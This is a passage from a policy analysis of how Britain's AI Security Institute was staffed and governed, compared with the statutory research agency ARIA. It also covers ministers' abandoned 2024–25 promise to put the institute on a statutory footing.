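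A department could not plausibly have closed a gap of this size with an allowance, so people who joined the institute from the leading companies probably accepted less money for other reasons, perhaps public service or the chance to test unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single developer could offer. The allowance made the pay cut smaller, and a researcher with a London mortgage might accept £145,000 instead of £300,000 but not £70,000.

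DSIT could pay people well above its own leadership without a statute. In 2025–26, 13 people in the department and its agencies earned more than its highest-paid director, who received between £205,000 and £210,000. The best paid of them received £312,000. The year before, there were 23 such people, and the highest paid received about £260,000. DSIT did not name them or their units, so it is unclear whether any of them worked at the institute.

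The director's pay looks less unusual beside that of the department's senior AI post. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported that DSIT was offering up to £174,000 for a director general, the grade above director, to lead on emerging technology and AI. Ollie Ilott, who had moved up from the institute, had been doing that work on an interim basis since August 2025, on a full-year salary of £135,000 to £140,000. The institute's next director could therefore have earned more than the official who had been running AI policy for the whole department.

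### Who came and who left

The institute had more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, in a department of almost 3,900 people, according to DSIT's annual report. Its full headcount was higher, because the technical count excludes policy and operations staff.

DSIT did not publish a breakdown of where the institute's staff had worked before, but the senior hires suggest a mixture of industry and universities. Besides Leung, from OpenAI, the institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also worked at DeepMind. Beaumont (2025) described colleagues "with direct experience of the frontiers of AI, drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review*. His audience included potential recruits, but the early hires fit his description.

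There is much less evidence on departures. Across DSIT, excluding its broadband agency, 12.8% of staff left the department in 2025–26 and 6.3% left the civil service. The most recent benchmark for the whole civil service, for 2024–25, was 7.1%, so DSIT's rate was not unusually high. But these figures cannot show whether the institute's rate was high, because if a quarter of its hundred technical staff had resigned in one year, DSIT's overall rate would have risen by less than a percentage point.

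The class approvals also create turnover, because somebody on a 24-month appointment has to leave, win a permanent post or persuade the department to extend the arrangement. Losing a head of testing every two years would seriously set back a research team, but a short appointment may attract researchers because it looks like a spell of public service between jobs in industry.

Civil servants who leave for outside jobs may have to apply for permission, for up to two years after leaving if they were senior and up to one year otherwise. Someone who spent a year testing a company's secret models and then joined its rival would be an obvious candidate for needing it. DSIT received 33 applications in 2025–26, approved all of them and attached conditions to 12. If applications from the institute's staff were treated much like those from the rest of the department, the rules probably deterred few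 recruits.

### Whether other units got the same terms

The institute had hiring terms that the rest of DSIT did not, so being inside a department does not explain them. The class approvals began as a pilot for the institute alone, and DSIT obtained them by arguing that the work was urgent. Leung, in a comment that the Commission published, called the institute part of "one of the government's highest-priority programmes". An ordinary DSIT team that needed a data specialist in 2024 could apply for an exception under the same Act, but it could not get a whole class of exceptions approved in advance.

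A team like this was more likely to turn to outside suppliers. DSIT and its agencies spent £92 million on temporary staff in 2025–26, up from £36 million a year earlier, and doubled their spending on consultants to £104 million. Part of the increase may have come from work DSIT took over from other parts of government that year.

The Commission later extended class approvals to other organisations, which makes the institute look more like the first user of a new procedure than a permanent exception. It went first because of its political standing. A less favoured team would probably have had to wait until others had shown the idea was safe.

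Other parts of government can also pay allowances to digital specialists under a common framework, but the institute was unusual in how much it paid, because an allowance larger than the salary is exceptional. The institute received rather less money than several of its neighbours. The same £2 billion for the AI action plan included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025 to back British AI firms. That unit was also part of the department and had no statute, yet it could spend twice as much as the institute had for four years. Ministers favoured AI in general, but they seem to have wanted growth from it more than testing.

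An executive agency could have used the same hiring exceptions, because its staff are civil servants. ARIA did not need them, because its Act lets it hire and pay outside civil service rules. In that sense, the Commission helped with a problem that the institute had only because it was part of the civil service. DSIT itself contributed the opening budget, officials who knew how to put a case to the Commission, and the pension, payroll and vetting arrangements that a new body would have had to build or buy.

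The arrangement's main weakness is that its favourable terms depend on continuing goodwill. The Commission can narrow a class approval, and a department can reduce an allowance for new recruits. The appointments DSIT notified in April 2025 expire around April 2027, and the people deciding whether to renew them will by then work for a different department under a different Prime Minister.

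## ARIA, a research agency created by Act of Parliament

Two years before the taskforce, ministers had set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which they intended not to depend on the goodwill of later ministers. ARIA pays scientists and engineers to attempt research that other funders would think too speculative, in fields from brain implants to engineered crops. It is a statutory corporation, and under its Act ministers cannot dissolve it before February 2032. From February 2023 to July 2026 DSIT was responsible for both ARIA and the institute. During that time the Secretary of State could have closed the institute by instructing officials, but would have needed Parliament to close ARIA.

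### Why its founders wanted a statute

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, championed a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency whose work led to the internet. Johnson's government announced ARIA in February 2021. *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA* (2021), a notice from the trade association techUK, put the initial funding at £800 million and described the agency as independent of government.

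Ministers' main argument for legislating when they introduced the bill was that ambitious, high-risk research needs patience and that the agency should have "the necessary long-term security" (Times Higher Education, *Ministers give 'high-risk' science funder 10 years to prove worth*, 2021). A funder of high-risk research should expect most projects to fail, and the failures usually show up years before the successes, so a minister looking for savings in the third year would see few successes. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, gave MPs the example of mRNA technology, which DARPA funded for a few years before anyone had evidence that it could help the immune system, and which proved its value only in the pandemic, about a decade after the work began.

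Ministers also wanted scientists to choose the projects, and they needed recruits to believe that this arrangement would last. In the Commons hearing published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Gur recalled that former colleagues at DARPA had doubted whether the new agency would be "independent, flexible and nimble". For somebody deciding whether to leave a university post or move from California, an Act was better evidence than a ministerial speech that the agency would stay independent.

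Some of the freedoms ministers wanted for ARIA needed legislation anyway, because other laws prevented them. For example, ministers could not exempt a publicly funded body from procurement law with a policy statement.

The guarantee means that if ARIA spends its money badly, the public has to put up with it until 2032 unless Parliament passes another Act.

### From announcement to first programmes

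The government introduced the bill on 2 March 2021, and it ran over two parliamentary sessions, according to its official page (UK Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, 2022). The Lords considered it between 2 November 2021 and 10 January 2022, and it received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill returns to the Lords*, 2022). Gur and the first chair, Matt Clifford, took up their appointments that summer. ARIA came into legal existence on 25 January 2023, about 23 months after the announcement, compared with a little over six months for the institute.

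The bill took just under a year to pass, about half of the 23 months needed to set up ARIA. Ministers then spent another eleven months finding leaders and agreeing terms with the Treasury, though they could have done some of this while the bill was going through Parliament. In 2024, three years after the announcement, ARIA reported on its website that its first programme directors, the scientists who design and run its research, had begun launching programmes. By comparison, the AI Security Institute was testing unreleased models ten months after its first funding.

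The delay showed how much an Act protects a new agency. By the time ARIA existed, Johnson and his successor, Liz Truss, had both left office, and ARIA had not made a single grant. Sunak's new government could easily have saved money by cutting a half-built directorate with no results and no patron. Because ARIA had an Act, its opponents would have had to explain why they were not carrying out Parliament's decision. The protection was incomplete, because Parliament had let the Secretary of State choose when the agency would come into being, and a hostile minister could have put off the date for a long time.

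### What the Act provides

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA its own legal personality. Section 1 reads: "A body corporate called the Advanced Research and Invention Agency is established." ARIA therefore signs its own contracts, and anyone with a claim against it sues ARIA itself. Schedule 1 provides that it is not "the servant or agent of the Crown" and that its property does not belong to the Crown. Its employees are not civil servants. ARIA can borrow money, accept gifts and form companies.

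**Functions.** ARIA may conduct scientific research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and share that knowledge, or pay others to do any of these. "Science" includes the social sciences. ARIA must have regard to the benefit to the United Kingdom, and section 3 lets it give particular weight to research that "carries a high risk of failure". That wording helps a chief executive who has to explain a failed project to the auditors. Gur told MPs that the broad mandate had been "very valuable" in attracting talent. Parliament's willingness to pass such a loose clause also weakens the argument that an Act in 2023 would have tied the taskforce to the wrong job.

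The Secretary of State appoints ARIA's chair and most of its other non-executive members, who must outnumber the executives. The government's chief scientific adviser automatically has a seat. Ministers chose the first chief executive, but the chair chooses later ones after consulting the other non-executives. A minister may refuse consent only where it is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". Chief executives serve terms of up to five years and can be appointed at most twice. The chair first used this power when Gur left. Clifford ran a search that drew 330 applicants, and Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA programme manager, took over in February 2026.

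The Act protects the chair much less than it protects executive members, whom ministers can remove only on national security grounds. A minister can remove the chair, or any other non-executive member except the chief scientific adviser, for absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate".

Section 5 lets the Secretary of State give ARIA directions about its work if the minister "considers" them necessary or expedient for national security, and ARIA must comply. Because the test is the minister's own view, and courts are reluctant to second-guess ministers on security, this power is wider than it looks. The Act gives ministers no general power to tell ARIA what to fund. Under section 6, ARIA must also give ministers any information they request in connection with their functions towards it.

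Ministers can abolish ARIA by regulations, a form of law that they write, but not "within ten years after the date on which this Act is passed". They must first consult ARIA, and the regulations must be "laid before and approved by a resolution of each House of Parliament". The ten-year bar does not bind Parliament, which can repeal the Act at any time.

Under section 4 of the Act, the Secretary of State "may make grants to ARIA." The section sets no minimum and no duty to pay, and it lets ministers attach conditions, including repayment. Parliament guaranteed the agency's existence for ten years but let the minister decide its funding.

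ARIA can hire whom it chooses without civil service competitions, but Schedule 1 to its Act requires the Secretary of State's consent to staff pay. According to DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the department and the agency work together, the Chancellor agreed in September 2022 that 24 senior posts could exceed the Treasury's pay thresholds for ten years. These are four executive posts and twenty for programme managers, scientists and heads of unit. The Act did not require the Treasury to grant this freedom. The Treasury did so by agreement, much as the institute got its pay allowances.

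ARIA is outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because Parliament did not add it to the bodies that Act covers; ARIA's own Act contains no exemption. Some other laws, such as data protection law, define a public authority by reference to the 2000 Act. Schedule 3 to ARIA's Act adds the agency to these by name so that they still apply to it. The public records rules, the equality duty and the Parliamentary Ombudsman's jurisdiction also apply.

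**Procurement.** Schedule 3 originally removed ARIA from the definition of a contracting authority in the regulations governing public contracts, so that it could buy research and equipment without formal tenders. The provision for England and the regulations it amended are no longer in force, and the Procurement Act 2023 now excludes ARIA separately. The Scottish provision remains in force and says that "contracting authority" "does not include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency".

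Much of ARIA's day-to-day independence comes from its framework agreement, not the Act. The agreement provides that "decisions on the programme portfolio will be set by ARIA, not ministers". It also lets ARIA "retain control over the timing and content of communications", an assurance the institute does not have. DSIT agreed that one business case, cleared with the Treasury, would cover ARIA's whole first settlement, whereas an ordinary body might need approval for each large programme. But the agreement "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities". A department could sign a similar agreement with one of its own directorates, although ministers would find it easier to ignore than ARIA's.

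### The two bodies side by side

| | The institute | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own; part of DSIT until July 2026, then of the Cabinet Office | Statutory corporation under the 2022 Act |
| Time to start | A little over six months from first funding to opening | About 23 months from announcement to legal existence |
| Who sets priorities | Ministers, who can change them by letter | ARIA, except for national security directions |
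| Pay | Civil service grades plus large technical allowances | Its own pay policy, with ministers' consent; 24 senior posts may exceed Treasury thresholds |
| Budget | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 | £1.22 billion planned over the same four years |
| Transparency | Freedom of information law applies through the department; no accounts of its own | Outside freedom of information law; publishes audited accounts, an annual report and the recipients of its funding |
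| How ministers can close it | By decision, with no vote | By a new Act until February 2032; after that, by regulations that both Houses approve |

Neither body is clearly more transparent. A journalist can request documents about the institute and appeal to the Information Commissioner if the department refuses, but has no such right with ARIA. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending for Parliament, does examine ARIA's accounts each year, though, so anyone can look up what ARIA spent, while the institute's spending is reported only as part of a department's total.

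ARIA has set its own priorities in practice. In August 2026 Fisher announced that it had merged its 14 research areas into seven, according to *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026), an article in The Sociable that is hostile to the agency. One of the merged areas was Mathematics for Safe AI, so ARIA was reorganising its own AI safety work, without needing a minister's permission, weeks after ministers had reorganised theirs.

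ARIA's independence gives it somewhat less access to the rest of government. When asked whether the agency wrote directly to the ministers responsible for industrial policy, Clifford told MPs that it tended to use DSIT as its channel to other departments. Gur admitted that he had kept ARIA "a little bit too distant" from policy and regulation. ARIA's neurotechnology programme began with almost no contact with regulators, and the agency later found that regulators needed the programme's knowledge. Researchers in a directorate would probably have made that contact sooner.

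### Closing each of them

Suppose that a minister decides in December 2026 that the institute and ARIA are both a waste of money.

To close the institute, the minister in charge of it at the Cabinet Office first clears the closure with the Prime Minister. Officials prepare advice on cost, and the permanent secretary, as accounting officer, considers whether closure is proper and good value. If it is not, the permanent secretary can ask for a written instruction and must then obey it. The department consults the unions, offers permanent staff other posts and lets the temporary appointments run out. It keeps the contracts and decides which grants to honour. Companies ask for their confidential material back. The minister will probably tell Parliament in a written statement, but MPs do not vote. The legal steps take a day, but the practical work might take a few months.

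The minister at the business department cannot dissolve ARIA by regulations until 24 February 2032. Closing it before then would require a bill. The minister would have to win a place for it in the government's programme, competing with departments that have more pressing business, and then get it through both Houses. ARIA's own bill took almost a year, and a similar timetable would give MPs, peers, universities and the firms ARIA funds that long to object. A government with a solid majority would eventually pass the bill if it cared enough, but very few governments would use a place in the programme to save about £300 million a year.

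An impatient minister would probably try to cut off ARIA's funding instead, since section 4 says only that the Secretary of State "may" make grants. ARIA would still exist, with a board and a seal, but it could not pay researchers under the contracts it had signed. By September 2025 it had committed about £450 million to research programmes. The minister would also risk losing in court. Since the Padfield case of 1968, judges have held that ministers must use a statutory power to further the purpose of the Act, and withholding all funding looks like a way round the ten-year bar. A deep cut at a spending review, which the minister could present as one saving among many, would be much easier to defend and might do nearly as much damage.

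The minister could also dismiss ARIA's chair and appoint someone who wanted to wind the work down. The new chair would need to persuade the executives or replace them. This would be slow and very public, and ARIA would still exist in law afterwards.

After February 2032, ARIA will be easier to close than the Audit Commission was, since that needed an Act. The minister consults ARIA, lays draft regulations and asks each House to approve them. Members can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them, the Commons usually debates them for no more than 90 minutes, and the Lords hardly ever votes them down. ARIA's formal review is also due in 2032.

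### Secrecy and American money

Critics objected to ARIA's exemption from freedom of information requests before it had awarded any funding. MTA, a manufacturing trade body, noted the controversy in its report on the agency's formal launch. The critics argued that an agency spending hundreds of millions of pounds based on a few people's judgement needs more scrutiny than other agencies, because nobody can check its choices against ordinary rules.

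The most detailed criticism came from an investigation with the Guardian. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA had given nearly £9 million to Rain Neuromorphics, an American chip company backed by Sam Altman, and could not establish whether the company was still trading. Normal Computing, which has an American parent, received £6 million under a deal that began three weeks after it set up its British arm. Pillar VC, an American venture capital firm, received £10.9 million to run fellowships a day after incorporating a UK subsidiary. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said it was "unclear" how this met the Act's aims.

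ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams and that it funds foreign organisations to bring their abilities to Britain, with contracts that protect the benefits. Both sets of figures can be true, since £52 million is about 12% of ARIA's commitments if those were near the £450 million that Gur gave MPs. The disagreement is about what counts as British, such as whether a three-week-old subsidiary is really based in the UK.

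Fisher faced the same complaint in the Lords in September 2026, when Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of the investment firms ARIA works with were American. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners" and take its best ideas. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), she answered that the firms had to set up in Britain and invest all the money there, and that whether a young company survived mattered more than where its investment came from.

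Gur told MPs that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret". Programme directors publish their ideas early and invite comments. For its research on cooling the climate, which includes work on reflecting sunlight, ARIA set up a committee of outside experts who can see all project information and voice concerns in public without permission. The committee cannot stop a project, because Gur thought committee decisions would squeeze out the unusual bets ARIA exists to make. ARIA also agreed to name the recipients of its programme funding, except those it withholds for national security.

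These are good practices and go further than those of many public bodies, but ARIA still decides what outsiders see. A freedom of information request might have uncovered why ARIA chose Rain Neuromorphics or who else applied, which the names of recipients do not show. People can ask the sponsor department for papers it holds about ARIA, but under the framework agreement ARIA is not expected to give the department more papers to help it answer such requests. The government could have protected the research and still let people ask about the spending, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

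### What happened to ARIA when DSIT was abolished

ARIA has now lost two sponsor departments. The business department, which had taken ARIA's bill through Parliament, was abolished in February 2023, two weeks after ARIA came into existence, and DSIT took over. In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT as well. The UK government's fact sheet assigned science to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade but did not mention ARIA. By September the new department was ARIA's sponsor, and ARIA's website described the agency as "created by an Act of Parliament".

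Responsibility for ARIA could pass to another minister without an amendment to the Act, because the Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any minister of that rank. ARIA kept its board, staff, contracts and research programmes but reported to different officials. The Act did not let it choose or keep its sponsor.

The new sponsor faced a difficult case almost immediately, because Clifford was about to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, described the events in a letter to Onwurah. Officials learned of the plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford could remain as chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The job became public on 2 September, Onwurah wrote to object on 4 September, and Clifford resigned on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt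 Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported Onwurah's view that "questions remain". McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November to manage the handover, with fortnightly reports to the department and a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.

Fisher told the Lords that ARIA "did not have a role in that decision". Under the Act she was right, since the minister appoints the chair and the department judged the conflict of interest. The statute protects ARIA from ministers' views on science, but it did not prevent its chair from having ties to an AI company. The safeguards that officials had agreed in private lasted four days after the job became public.

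### Where the comparison fails

ARIA controls its own publications and the institute does not, although the institute needs that control more. ARIA funds outsiders, so ministerial interference would send money to the wrong projects. The institute mostly does research itself, including testing models, so interference could give the public or an allied government the wrong answer about whether a model is dangerous.

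ARIA also needs no secret information, and applicants come to it because they want funding. The institute relies on companies voluntarily giving it access to unreleased models and on intelligence agencies voluntarily sharing what they know about weapons. ARIA's success in attracting researchers is therefore no evidence that a statutory corporation would have been as successful in getting those companies and agencies to cooperate.

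Ministers gave ARIA ten years because its results might take that long. That reason applies less well to the institute, which tests models that are out of date within months. A different reason to make the institute permanent is that companies and foreign partners need to know that the people who hold their secrets will still be answerable for them next year.

Copying ARIA's Act would also give the institute less freedom than it gives ARIA. Section 5 lets ministers direct ARIA only on grounds of national security, and few of ARIA's projects involve national security. Most of the institute's work does, so a minister could use the same power over almost all of it. To protect the institute's findings from such directions, a drafter would have to write a narrower power or a separate right to publish.

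ARIA's Act does not guarantee its funding. Its grant comes out of its sponsor department's budget, Parliament votes on it as part of that department's total, and any part that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the year lapses. ARIA had a larger budget than the institute because ministers wanted to spend more on it, and the Act would have let them give it nothing.

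## The promise to make the institute an arm's-length body

By the summer of 2024 ministers were offering the institute some of the legal protection that ARIA already had. Labour won the general election of 4 July, and three weeks later the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that legislation would make the institute permanent. He and his colleagues repeated the promise in different words over the next six months, but they never introduced a bill.

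### What ministers promised

Labour's first promises on AI were about companies and did not mention the institute. In February 2024, when Kyle was the party's technology spokesman in opposition, he said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their testing data, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. In its June manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said more cautiously that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) lists a named bill beside each of the promises on employment rights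 and English devolution, but none beside the promise on AI.

Nine days later, Kyle said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that the same legislation would put the institute "on a statutory footing" with a permanent remit. He said he would consult on the plans "shortly".

In November Kyle went further at a Financial Times conference. He said the bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to an excerpt from the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Reports differed on when he would present the bill. According to the excerpt, it would be in the current Parliament, which could have lasted until 2029, while Tech Monitor reported that it would be in the current session, which ended in spring 2026.

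Kyle explained the promise most fully to MPs on 3 December (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). He wanted a body with a long-term future and clear objectives "set in statute", which would not get drawn into "the rough and tumble of politics" and which no minister, "including me", could play games with. The government last made the promise in January 2025, in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the official response to a plan that Matt Clifford had written for Kyle. Clifford had recommended only that ministers support and expand the institute. They agreed, and added that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body".

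| Date | Occasion | What ministers or the party promised for the institute | What they promised for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Nothing | Binding regulation |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech | Nothing | "Requirements" |
| 26 July 2024 | Written statement | A statutory footing and a permanent remit | Requirements on a small number of companies |
| 6 November 2024 | Conference speech | Arm's-length status and independence | Existing voluntary agreements made binding |
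| 3 December 2024 | Commons committee | Arm's-length status, with objectives in statute | The voluntary code made law, unchanged |
| 13 January 2025 | Response to Clifford's plan | Status as a "statutory body" | A consultation on legislation |

These promises differ in substance. In July Kyle offered permanence and did not mention independence. In November he offered independence from his own department. In January the government promised only a legal existence. That alone would not have stopped ministers from giving the institute orders, as they can give Great British Energy. Kyle combined permanence, independence and statutory objectives only in December.

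Ministers intended to put legal duties on companies and never promised the institute legal powers of its own. A duty to submit models for testing would in practice have given the institute's staff a right of access, whatever the institute's legal form. Kyle did not tell the committee who would enforce the duties or what the penalties would be. He stressed that he was "not changing the voluntary code itself" and would only give it a statutory basis.

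### What supporters wanted the new body to do

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, made the most detailed case for the change in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published in September 2024 between Kyle's first two statements. One of its six authors, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was DSIT's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. The paper proposed an independent arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control". It argued that the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, depended on companies trusting its technical judgement, and that they would trust it more if politicians had less say over it.

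They wanted the new body to develop better ways of testing and monitoring models, promote international standards and help outside assessors check developers' safety practices. It would not carry out every test that a new law required, because they thought companies should be responsible for showing that their products were safe, perhaps by paying private auditors. They also wanted Parliament to give it a mandate to share information with other regulators and the public, within limits that protected trade secrets. In return, it would have to publish more about its funding and spending.

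They cited the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health information in England, as a model. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner holds the enforcement powers. They also warned ministers about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that was meant to become independent but never did. They believed this had made it less effective, but offered no evidence.

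ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI because it believes the technology could cause human extinction, wanted a much more powerful body. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, it proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator under DSIT, with three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.
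- Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model for AI work, can do that, so the rule would have covered many fairly ordinary data centres.
- Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

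The regulator could also ban particular capabilities, including AI systems that improve other AI systems, and a board within it could order a company to shut a model down. ControlAI told readers that the government had already promised this move "from advisory to statutory body", but that reads too much into the January sentence. A statutory body can have only an advisory role, as the Climate Change Committee does, and ministers had not offered the institute any power to license or prohibit.

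The Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI disagreed about whether the people who test models should also police the companies that make them. The Tony Blair Institute thought that enforcement would destroy the AI Security Institute's position as a trusted technical adviser. Under ControlAI's proposal, companies could not operate lawfully without a licence, so the regulator would not need their trust. Drug regulators work on this basis, and manufacturers must give them a great deal of confidential data.

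The weakness in ControlAI's scheme is that most frontier developers are American. The Tony Blair Institute warned that Britain could hardly stop a model's worldwide release without other countries' help, and that fines have a limited effect on how such companies behave. A British shutdown order would bind a company's British business, and the company might keep the model out of Britain. ControlAI proposed nothing to deal with this.

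The Tony Blair Institute wanted the new body to "monitor and publicly report compliance" and suggested that, for a time, ministers might impose penalties based on its evidence. A company would surely treat testers whose reports could lead to a fine much as it treats a regulator. If trust depends on keeping testing and enforcement apart, the institute's own scheme did not separate them enough.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and an engineer who has worked on machine learning for decades, made the proposal closest to what Kyle had described. He told the Lords in June 2026 that he had prepared a bill to make the institute an independent statutory body. It would assess advanced systems before and after release and advise Parliament as well as the government. He had entered the bill in the ballot that decides which peers' own bills get priority, but it was not drawn. His main reason for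 the bill was that a future government with the views of the current American President could repurpose the institute "overnight" or shut it down. Donald Trump's administration had set a precedent in June 2025 by renaming the American institute and giving it new priorities without needing Congress.

He also wanted the institute to advise on whether AI systems designed by other AI systems were safe to use in Britain or should be banned. Ministers would have imposed any bans, and could have acted quickly using Henry VIII powers, which let them amend Acts of Parliament by regulations.

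The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity that studies the effects of AI on society, made a broader case for regulation. Two peers used its work in the same debate. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, quoted its view that the government's approach was "chronically insufficient", and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited its finding that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He added that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way of keeping pace with other countries. These figures support the case for regulation, but they are little evidence about who should employ the AI Security Institute's researchers, because respondents were asked about a regulator.

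### How the promise lapsed

The first delay was to the consultation. In July 2024 Kyle had promised it "shortly", and the government's response to Clifford set a timetable of spring 2025 for the whole recommendation. In June 2026 Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, was still asking when the consultation would begin, and the minister who replied gave no date.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill from before Christmas to the summer at the earliest. It described a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright.

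In July 2025 Feryal Clark answered an MP's question about statutory powers under the heading "AI Security Institute", but her reply did not mention the institute. She cited the AI Opportunities Action Plan as the source of her policy of leaving most AI systems to existing regulators. Six months earlier, the government had announced in its response to the same plan that the institute would become a statutory body. Clark neither repeated nor withdrew that commitment.

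Kyle, who had made the promise, left the department in the September 2025 reshuffle. In October a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, replied by describing its research on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems, and repeated the line about regulating AI at the point of use. Both questions were about powers, which the government had never promised the institute, so a minister could decline them without breaking the pledge. Neither questioner asked what had happened to the statutory body.

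MPs raised the institute's legal basis more directly on 10 December, in a debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on them. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* records that Shockat Adam, an independent MP, called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill that session. He asked for "a strengthened statutory remit" for the institute, although it had no statutory remit at the time. He seems to have wanted Parliament to use a statute to settle what the institute studied, and to restore the work on bias and discrimination that ministers had removed earlier that year.

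A week later Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, said in a written answer that the institute's role was to "build an evidence base on these risks" so that the government could understand them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That is a fair description of a directorate, but a year earlier Kyle had told MPs that the institute should also serve the country and the industry, and should be outside ministers' control.

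By the following spring the government had dropped the legislation. The King's Speech of May 2026 included no AI bill, but it included a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

In a short question in the Lords on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes asked ministers for their view of the case for a general AI law. He had been trying to pass one himself since November 2023. His AI (Regulation) Bill, which was separate from the institute's promised conversion, would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and find gaps between them. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025 without government support, and it lapsed when the session ended, before his June question.

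Parallel Parliament (2026) published the whole exchange. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, reminded his own government that it had promised binding rules on the most powerful models, and asked why it had dropped them. Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, praised the institute at length. She said it had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. She promised the institute its funding under the spending review and "heartily" agreed with remarks about it by peers including Tarassenko, but did not respond to his proposal to make it statutory.

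Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, pressed Lloyd to explain the change of policy. He described the original commitment as a "cross-sector" law, but Labour had promised something much narrower, aimed at a few developers. Lloyd answered the question as he had put it, saying that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors best.

### The reasons for the retreat

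Lloyd's reason does not explain the retreat, because Kyle had already accepted it when he made the promise. In July 2024 he told Parliament that his legislation would "avoid creating new rules for those using AI". In December he gave the committee the same description of AI as a general-purpose technology and argued that the bill should therefore be narrow. Ministers could have left hospitals and banks to their existing regulators and still legislated for the institute.

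The Guardian gave two reasons in February 2025. Ministers wanted to align themselves with Trump's new administration, which was hostile to AI regulation, and they worried that a bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The first reason fits the timing, since Britain had joined the United States earlier that month in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The previous September, the Tony Blair Institute had advised ministers that the American election could affect how US companies and politicians received the bill.

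By June 2026 American policy was a much weaker excuse for holding back. That week Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal review of new frontier models. Baroness Alexander told the Lords that the order compelled companies to submit them, while Lord Taylor treated the scheme as voluntary. Either way, the US government was doing more to examine models before release than when British ministers first held back. Lloyd did not mention the order in her reply.

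The growth agenda probably mattered more, since it outlasted the change in Washington. Alexander, a supporter of the government, told the Lords that Britain "fears impeding growth" and pointed to Europe as a warning. Kyle had first argued that the bill would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers. By 2026 the government was pursuing growth through a bill that relaxed rules.

Another possible reason is the government's campaign against quangos. In March 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced the abolition of NHS England, and in April the Cabinet Office began a review of more than 300 arm's-length bodies, asking departments to justify each one. It would have been awkward for DSIT to propose a new one that spring. But none of the ministers who answered questions about the institute gave this as a reason, and the government still set up new bodies when it wanted them. That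 year Parliament passed the Great British Energy Act and another Act that set up a football regulator.

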